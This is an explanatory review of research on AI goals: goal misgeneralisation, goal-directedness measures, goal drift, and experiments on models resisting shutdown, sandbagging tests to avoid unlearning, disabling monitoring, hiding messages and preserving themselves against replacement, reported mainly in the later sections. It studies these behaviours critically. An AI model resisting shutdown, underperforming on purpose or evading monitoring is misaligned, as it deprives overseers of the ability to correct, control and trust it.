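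The definition of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. A system counts as capable if a little extra tuning would be enough. An agent that couldn't pick out a coin away from the wall would have a capability problem instead. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They gave an agent that had already trained for 200 million steps another 100,000 steps aimed at the coin, and its success rate rose to 71.70%, so the ability seems to have been partly there already. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the method is proprietary, so an independent repetition would be useful.

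The experiments show that the coin's position has little influence on where the agent goes, which is enough to predict its behaviour in many new levels. I don't expect a better test to settle completely whether such a simple agent doesn't want the coin or doesn't recognise it. These explanations would predict different behaviour only if some change could make the coin recognisable to the agent without also teaching it to value the coin.

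Some of the examples Shah and colleagues collected are clearer. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received the penalties as input, so it had the information to notice the mistake, but it may never have learned to use it that way. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

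In another example, researchers showed DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked problems that each required asking for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and then gave the correct answer. It could evidently do the arithmetic, so the unnecessary question fits a goal of asking something before answering. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents or desires that goal.

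### Preventing and predicting the wrong goal

The simplest remedy is to vary the same things in training as in the test. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. But developers have to think of moving the coin, and they can't think of everything that will change once a system is in use.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that makes better use of rare cases. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and one level in 100 has it somewhere other than the end. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1 points per level on average, which ordinary training may fail to correct. On the unusual levels, though, it can lose all 10. This loss is called *regret*, and the proposed training makes the worst regret as small as possible. The paper proves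 that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In simulated grids, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the policy the theory describes.

It would also help to predict which of several possible goals an agent will learn. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it usually followed colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find either one object, such as a red cross, or two in succession, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects.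 Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did.

These choices were mostly consistent, though nothing in the training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores determining how often the agent chooses one object over the other. If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the others.

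Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training often survived the second, and that reversing the two stages could change the final preferences, so an agent's latest training task is an incomplete guide to its goals. They built a model, inspired by Rescorla's work on how animals learn associations, to predict an agent's preferences from its whole training history. In the model, training adjusts a few hidden quantities that determine the agent's choices. The model predicted preferences well, including for some kinds of training history it hadn't been fitted to, though only for agents in small mazes.

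### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues ask how an experimenter could tell whether a system is an agent. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

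Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 0.9, and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

because it can also slip to the left and find the cheese there. Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese changes the better choice:

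| Chance of going where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the mouse should choose left so that it slips to the right. A mouse that was just attracted to the side with the cheese would get this wrong.

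The procedure looks for *decisions*, which are the variables an agent sets, and *utilities*, which are the variables it values for their own sake. For the mouse it works like this:

1. Change the ice while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the mouse's policy changes. Then do the same with the usual place of the cheese. The policy should respond to both.
2. Hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and change the ice again. The policy should no longer respond, which shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting cheese leads to nothing further in this example, so it counts as a utility.
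3. Move the mouse at random, whatever it chooses, and change the usual place of the cheese again. If the policy now stops responding, it had been responding because of what the choice would bring about, so the choice is a decision.

The last step resembles contingency degradation, in which pressing a lever no longer affects how much food arrives.

The experimenter therefore has to vary both the value of each variable and how it depends on its causes. For the mouse, this includes making the floor always carry it where it chose, always carry it the other way, or move regardless of its choice. The mouse must also have a chance to learn about each change, for instance over many trials. Moving the cheese once without warning doesn't meet this condition, and neither does moving the coin after a CoinRun agent has finished training.

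As a result, Kenton and colleagues don't generally count trained game-playing programs as agents. The programs' policies are frozen, so they can't adapt, just as a thermostat can't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known it would control a cooler. Similarly, a program and its training process together count as an agent. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, training produced a program that behaved differently, which is the kind of adaptation the definition requires.

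The procedure is guaranteed to find the right decisions and utilities only if further assumptions hold, including that agents always choose optimally, which many of the identification theorems also assume. It can also count two agents with the same utility, such as a person and a helpful robot, as one. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the mouse wants cheese only because it is hungry, and the experimenter leaves hunger out, the procedure will identify cheese as something the mouse values for its own sake.

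*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can find an agent in one causal diagram of a system and none in another, even when the two diagrams describe essentially the same causes and effects. It also objects that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, and proposes measuring how goal-directed a system's behaviour is.

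## 2024 to 2026: Measuring how goal-directed a language model is

The score proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is the amount by which a suggested goal improves our predictions of an agent's behaviour. Suppose that cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, with equal probability, and the mouse walks towards it 80% of the time. To score how far the mouse pursues the cheese:

1. Imagine a range of mice, from one that always avoids the cheese to one that always reaches it. Apart from that, each moves as randomly as possible.
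2. Pick the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here, it also walks towards the cheese 80% of the time.
3. For each move the real mouse makes, take the logarithm of the probability that the imaginary mouse would have made it, and average the results.
4. Subtract the average for a mouse that moves at random.

With natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

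A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental.

The score is lower for easy goals. In a small simulated grid, the scores of optimal agents fell as the researchers enlarged the target, because more routes could reach it by luck. The score also can't separate means from ends. The paper proves that if a mouse can affect its hunger only by getting cheese, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards its hunger. To find out which mattered to the mouse, an experimenter would have to break the link between them, for instance by feeding the mouse beforehand.

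The measure is awkward to apply to language models. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if the goal is simply to take those actions, so it would be pointless to score a language model on the text it writes. Imperfect performance is also hard to interpret, since a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not be trying its hardest or may have a poor sense of smell.

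### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated lack of ability from lack of pursuit by comparing a model's result with the best it could have achieved with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

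By this measure, the thermostat with the weak heater would score 1 even though the room stays cold, because its heater is running at full power.

The hard part is estimating what a model could have done. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues took the errors from that separate task, added them to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, and calculated which two blocks the model would have picked. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities would give 17, and the model's towers average 16.5, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. (These figures are invented.)

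Most of the eight models tested scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Longer prompts didn't explain the drop in performance.

The score also differed from task success. In one task, models had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, with some of their actions randomly replaced. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models in the larger one.

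Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

These results depend on the assumption that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less capable than it is, and therefore more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage them from measuring a block twenty times. A low score shows that a model did less than it could for the assigned goal, but not whether it was pursuing something else.

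Agents sometimes seem to lack persistence because they don't keep track of their progress. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep working until they have completed a requested number of items. Agents often submitted duplicates or declared the job finished too early. On one kind of task, agents with a standard controller, the program that manages their steps, never completed the job. With a controller that kept track of the remaining work, they succeeded 25–50% of the time. An observer who saw only the standard agents could easily have thought that they weren't trying to reach the requested number.

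### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that was told to walk to a goal square on grids of 7 to 15 cells a side. The model read the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but in full mazes 67% of its moves were optimal.

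Some of these mistakes might have come from a preference for certain directions. In *Introducing Project Telos*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues describe an early run in which the model chose to move from each of two neighbouring squares to the other, so an agent following its choices would have walked back and forth forever. For the later study, they rotated, reflected or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, and none of them significantly affected performance.

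This is evidence that the model doesn't depend on one orientation of the grid, but weaker evidence against a preference for, say, moving left. Such a preference would help on some random grids and hurt on others, both before and after a rotation, so the effects could cancel out in the comparison. A more informative test would check whether rotating a grid changes the model's performance on it more than rerunning the model on the unrotated grid does.

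The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those took it towards the key, or roughly 2% of all moves. Some of these would have been towards the key by chance, which Lee and McShea's measure of persistence corrects for.

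In another grid, two paths to the goal were equally short, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. To know how much of this was due to the key, we would need to know how often the model takes the same path without the key.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This is plausible, and the results support some attraction to the key. An experimenter could measure how strong that attraction is by placing the key farther and farther from the route, much as the mink researchers made their doors heavier.

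The prompt stated the goal, so the study tests how well the model pursues a known goal rather than discovering an unknown one. It comes closest to discovering one when the model fetches a useless key, which nobody asked it to do. The researchers also examined the model's internal states.

### Is the goal in the agent or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score depends on how the observer describes the agent, its surroundings and the goal. For example, a mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not settle for cheese tomorrow. An observer can always add another detail to the description and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it.

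They also give cases in which the first measure fails. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the mouse scores 0 even if it is searching everywhere. If there are two mice, and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

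*Measuring Goal-Directedness* had already accepted part of this criticism. It describes its score as the evidence from a chosen set of variables, and warns that a low score may only mean the observer left out the right variable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit by specifying which candidate goals it is relative to.

I find this reply mostly convincing. Once an observer has chosen a description, the agent's behaviour determines the score. If two descriptions predict different behaviour, an experimenter can test them by putting cheese back in the grid, feeding the mouse first, offering it cream cheese, or taking the other mouse away. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this list never ends, so no series of experiments will establish one complete description of what the mouse wants. But an incomplete description can still be useful if it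 predicts what the mouse will do in the situations we care about. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

The objection is stronger when people compare scores. The maximum score on the first measure grows with the number of choices an agent makes, so a higher score in a larger maze doesn't necessarily mean that the agent pursues the goal more strongly. Bellot and colleagues proved bounds showing that even a perfect score in familiar surroundings doesn't settle what an agent will do in new ones.

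### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal *goal drift*. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's text, told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal, without directly telling the agent to change. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned goal without these messages, and 60% with them, its drift was the difference, 0.2.

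With a simple prompt, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced drift. The agents may have drifted more from the profit goal because they preferred low emissions, but Arike and colleagues point out that the messages favoring low emissions may have been more persuasive.

In a harder test, agents had to pursue profits first so that they could reduce emissions later, and they had to recognise when to switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so an experimenter who looked only at purchases would have missed some of the drift.

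To test why a long first phase made switching harder, Arike and colleagues replaced it with meaningless text of the same length. Most agents drifted much less, so length alone wasn't the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, and found more drift. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as overtrained rats repeat a turn. However, an agent that copies random strings buys nothing, which is scored as drift, so the test shows that agents copy but not that copying caused the original drift.

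In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift under pressure. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many carried on in the same direction. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently across the experiments. In a simulated emergency room, most of the same models recovered fully after taking over, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

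Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini sometimes left old stocks unsold, but it stopped doing so when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

### What the drift leans towards

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested which goals models favour by assigning each of two competing values in turn. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini had to write payment software that checked users' permissions either as quickly or as securely as possible, while comments in the code argued for the other value. When told to favour speed, the agent violated that instruction more and more often, and by the ninth of twelve tasks it did so in all ten runs. When told to favour security, it showed little drift.

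Reversing the assignment is a good control, because an agent that was just forgetful or easily persuaded should drift in both directions. The control works only if the comments on both sides are equally persuasive, and some were close to orders. One cited auditors and immediately banned the export of users' personal data. A sensible human programmer might well have stopped to ask which instruction to follow.

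Not all the models leaned towards safety. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted from protecting privacy towards providing more useful data, and wrote messages stating that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

An agent that changes course because of new information may be doing its job well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. Both count as departures from the assigned goal in a drift score.

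### Preferences that change with the task

Other researchers ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes and look for values that nobody assigned. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models, and concluded that larger models have more coherent values. The models' choices stayed much the same when the researchers translated or rephrased the questions.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues instead varied the task the model was doing when it made a choice. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, either with no context or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the models' preferences stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that valued one life in one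 region as much as two in another might value it as much as five when the task changed.

The earlier tests had used disturbances that hardly affected the choices, as if a biologist had tested an ant's sense of distance only with hills. Asking the question without context isn't neutral. When ranking countries, all five models favoured richer ones more without context than they did on average.

These shifts don't show that the models' own preferences changed. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose, just as a novelist can write a villain's lines. To distinguish a changed preference from an imitated one, an experimenter could keep the writing task the same and give the choice real consequences for something else the model is doing.

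Wording alone sometimes changes models' choices substantially. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice between individual and group interests, described in two logically equivalent ways. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under the first description and 68.8% of the time under the second. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

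On the other hand, Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that preferences about flights, restaurants and consumer products depended more on which model they asked than on how they worded the prompt. So models differ in fairly stable ways, at least on everyday choices. For the trade-offs that matter most to safety, a developer would do better to measure a model's preferences in the kind of task it will perform.

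## 2025 and 2026: Separating the possible motives of a misbehaving model

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but that OpenAI did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

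Both explanations fit what happened. Researchers have made more progress with simulated misbehaviour, because they can run the same scenario hundreds of times and change one detail.

### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models avoid shutdown. The models were working through a list of maths problems when they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often avoided the shutdown, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow it.

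A model might resist shutdown to protect itself. Its training might have taught it to put finishing a task above obeying orders. Or its orders might have been unclear, since the user wanted it to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this.

A team at Google DeepMind tried to separate these motives using a similar set-up and the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it went straight on to the next problem and so let the shutdown happen. It did so in 7% of 1,000 runs when the instructions didn't mention shutdown, and in 84% when they said in advance that it must comply. The team then made three further changes:

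| Change | If the model protects itself | If it puts the task above its orders | If its orders were unclear | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that shutdown comes before the task | Still resists | Still resists | Complies | 100% of runs |
| Also say that a newer model will replace it | Resists more | Still resists | Complies | 100% of runs |
| Keep the original instructions, but ask for shutdown only after the task | Still resists | Complies | Complies | 100% of runs |

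Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the clearer instructions removed the resistance in all three models the team tested. Those instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen. Gemini had sometimes stopped responding in a mistaken attempt to comply, which accounted for part of its apparent resistance.

This is strong evidence that unclear orders caused most of the resistance in these models, but weaker evidence that the models have no preference at all for staying on. Once a clear order has reduced resistance to zero, a slight preference won't show, because the order outweighs it. To detect such a preference, an experimenter should raise the stakes while the model still resists some of the time. Palisade did roughly this. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling models they would never run again modestly increased resistance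 in those that already showed it.

Palisade also responded by writing clearer instructions and testing later models. In October, TRT World (2025) reported that most models complied, but that Grok 4 and o3 still sometimes resisted. Thorstad gives rates from Palisade's full study of thirteen models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With such an instruction in the user's message, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

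Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the opposite for Grok 4, whose resistance rate rose from 93% to 97% under an instruction with the same wording about priority. The instruction's placement may explain the difference, since Palisade found that placement changes how often models resist. If so, any resistance rate quoted for Grok 4 should come with the exact wording and placement of its instructions.

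Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put completing tasks above following instructions carefully. This would explain why Grok 4 responded so little to the milder clarifications. A good test would be to ask Grok 4 to shut down only after it had finished, as the DeepMind team did with other models. If it complied, it had probably resisted shutdown before in order to finish the task.

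A model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems is still somewhat worrying, even if it places no value on its own survival. Its behaviour fits a prediction from theories of AI risk that an agent with almost any goal will avoid shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. A clear instruction can fix the problem if models reliably obey it, but developers have to know which instruction to give, and in this case they found effective wording only after seeing models resist.

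Thorstad is more sceptical about the experiments' wider significance. Nothing bad would have happened if the models had kept doing maths, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown to continue something catastrophic. Thorstad also notes that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

### Failing a test on purpose

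An AI model may have a reason to do badly on a test. Gerson and Aditya studied a scenario in which a model learns from a document that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, its developers will not deploy it and will make it unlearn some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1 can score nearly 100% on these questions, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

R1's chain of thought suggested that it was trying to do what its users wanted, although it looked as though it was protecting itself. According to the prompt, the evaluators wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed. Since the document stated that models with high scores would not be deployed, R1 often concluded that its users wanted a low score.

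Gerson and Aditya made two new versions to remove this confusion. Both left out the sentence about deployment and lengthened the document. The first also labelled the consequences of a high score as information for developers, which models should ignore. The second moved the consequences to a list of past changes at the end of the document, with a note that the policy still applied. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% in the first version and 4.2% in the second, close to its rate when it had a reason to do well. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0%.

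They conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores. R1's chain of thought supports this, but besides clarifying the instructions, the new versions made the threat less prominent, and one told the model to ignore it. A model that had been trying to avoid unlearning might therefore have scored higher too. Leaving the document as it was and adding a plain request for the highest possible score would be more informative.

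Gerson and Aditya built more than 20 scenarios and drew five principles for designing them from that work. The behaviour should have several plausible causes, and it should be surprising given what we know of the model's training. The instructions should have only one reasonable meaning, nothing in the scenario should nudge the model towards misbehaving, and the situation should be realistic.

One of their own scenarios shows how a nudge can make a model's motive harder to infer. A model that had to report on every file in a folder found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The note told it to leave one file out because mentioning that file would lead to retraining. A model that left the file out might have wanted to avoid retraining or just followed the advice.

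These principles are hard to satisfy all at once. Gerson and Aditya found that current models rarely misbehave consistently unless the scenario is somewhat contrived.

### A warning from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that research on scheming has repeated some of the mistakes made in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

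The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim only asked for an orange again and again.

Summerfield and colleagues object that much of the research on scheming relies on anecdotes and lacks proper hypotheses and controls. They also think that researchers often overstate their results and have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In a study of models playing chess, for example, the researchers defined cheating to include unexpected moves, although a model may make such moves simply because it plays badly.

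They suggest a control for studies of shutdown. A model's instructions might tell it to recommend one dessert but also mention that another is better. Nobody would worry if the model wavered between the two. A model that has to finish a task and also shut itself down faces the same kind of conflict, and may waver for the same reason. If models waver as often over desserts as over shutdown, their wavering over shutdown is no evidence that they want to survive.

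They also object that the model may be role-playing. An actor can improvise convincingly as a gangster without being violent at home, and a model that blackmails someone in an elaborate fictional company may likewise be playing the part that the story seems to call for.

### Varying twelve things independently

Other researchers at the Institute took up some of these criticisms in a much larger experiment. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model selects important messages for a chief executive and can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 factors, six of which they called strategic because they affect what a model with goals of its own might gain or lose by misbehaving.

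| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions not to act against people's wishes |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the model's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
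| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Label for its written reasoning |

They chose the settings at random and independently for each run, except for a few factors that didn't suit a particular scenario. This is the same precaution as varying the floor of the T-shaped maze independently of the pill. In total, they ran 23 models 628,653 times and found misbehaviour in 21% of runs.

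To estimate the effect of each factor, they used *logistic regression*, which works with odds instead of percentages:

log(odds of misbehaviour) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b depends on the model and the scenario, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An *odds ratio* is the number by which a change multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise these odds to 0.375, a chance of about 27%. It would raise a 2% chance to about 3% and a 50% chance to 60%.

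Odds ratios make it easier to compare changes in rare and common behaviour. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes the behaviour five times as common and the second makes it only slightly more common. Their odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2.

### How tuning a scenario biases the comparison

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they revised them until the model misbehaved. Many researchers do this, and it can bias the comparison that follows.

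Suppose a model misbehaves 4% of the time, whether or not it faces replacement. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat of replacement, runs each 50 times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. By luck alone, the model will probably misbehave in about 5 of that version's 50 runs, or 10%. The researcher then removes the threat, runs the scenario again and gets about 4%. The threat seems to have more than doubled the rate, although it had no effect.

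Rerunning the threatening version would expose this kind of luck, but a subtler bias would remain. After a long search, a researcher may find a scenario that produces misbehaviour only with its exact combination of details. Almost any change would then reduce misbehaviour, so a drop after removing the threat wouldn't show that the threat mattered more than the other details.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and settings, rather than only on the combination most likely to produce misbehaviour. They chose some settings more often than others, for example including a conflict of goals 75% of the time, and they acknowledge that this leaves some room for bias. Their precautions also don't make the scenarios more natural.

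### What the twelve factors explained

The strategic factors explained slightly over half of what all twelve factors explained together. To see how the researchers calculated this share, suppose the strategic factors alone improve the predictions by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic factors add 60 if included first and 100 − 50 = 50 if included last. The average is 55, which is 55% of the total. The actual share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

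The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that the split depends on which factors the researchers included, so the effects of single factors are more informative. Instructions against acting contrary to people's wishes and instructions about acting independently both had large effects. Stated goals and conflicts between goals also had large effects, each with an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict clearly affected a model's behaviour in a given scenario, it increased misbehaviour.

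More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this effect came from one scenario, in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as misbehaviour because the decision was urgent. When the researchers left out this scenario and three others open to innocent explanations, the effects of goals and conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

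Another of the four omitted scenarios had the highest rate of misbehaviour, 51%. Models had to check records of earlier AI runs for cheating, and many recommended deployment without having read all the records, which could easily be carelessness.

The Institute concludes that earlier reports of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. Leaving out the ambiguous scenarios hardly changes the results for the less capable models, but it greatly reduces the support for this conclusion for the more capable ones.

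### Misbehaviour that can't achieve anything

Varying whether misbehaviour would achieve anything is particularly useful because it resembles contingency degradation, in which an animal's action no longer affects whether food arrives. In one example, a model could fail to send a message, but its user was due to meet the recipient later that day and could pass on the information then. Removing the effect of misbehaviour should make it less common in a model that is trying to change the outcome, but not in one that is responding to the drama of the situation.

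This factor had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models acted more in response to striking features of the story than for the sake of consequences.

This conclusion depends on whether the models noticed that misbehaving was pointless. A rat has many chances to learn that pellets arrive anyway, whereas a model might have to work this out from one calendar entry. The researchers say these clues were usually subtler than the threats and conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs. They didn't systematically measure whether the models understood the clues.

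An experimenter could pause a copy of the model just before it acts and ask it whether the action would work. If the model answered correctly and the factor still had little effect on its behaviour, the evidence that expected consequences weren't driving the misbehaviour would be much stronger.

The researchers also tested whether this factor mattered more when a model had a stated goal or when nobody would review its actions. They found no significant difference, but they would also have found none if the models had missed the clues.

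### Deletion or restriction

In newer experiments, Zhang and colleagues studied agents that must make a decision about themselves, such as whether to accept shutdown, report their own mistakes or hand their work to a replacement. A simulated person leaves the decision to the agent, which can then act through tools. The researchers counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the reason. By this definition, 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

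To find out why, they changed one feature at a time in 12 of the scenarios. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which the agents blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Runs in which the agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while runs in which they cited their task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, runs that cited the task fell to about 6%, and runs that cited the agent's fate did not change. If the agents had only a general tendency to resist change, both kinds of run should have become rarer together.

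The reasons agents give are not very strong evidence, however, because an agent can hardly cite its deletion when the scenario no longer threatens it. The fall in blocked outcomes is better evidence, but deletion is also harder to undo than restriction, and a careful agent might hesitate before any irreversible step. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a particularly large fall, of 39 percentage points. It often hesitated by handing the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues agree can be reasonable.

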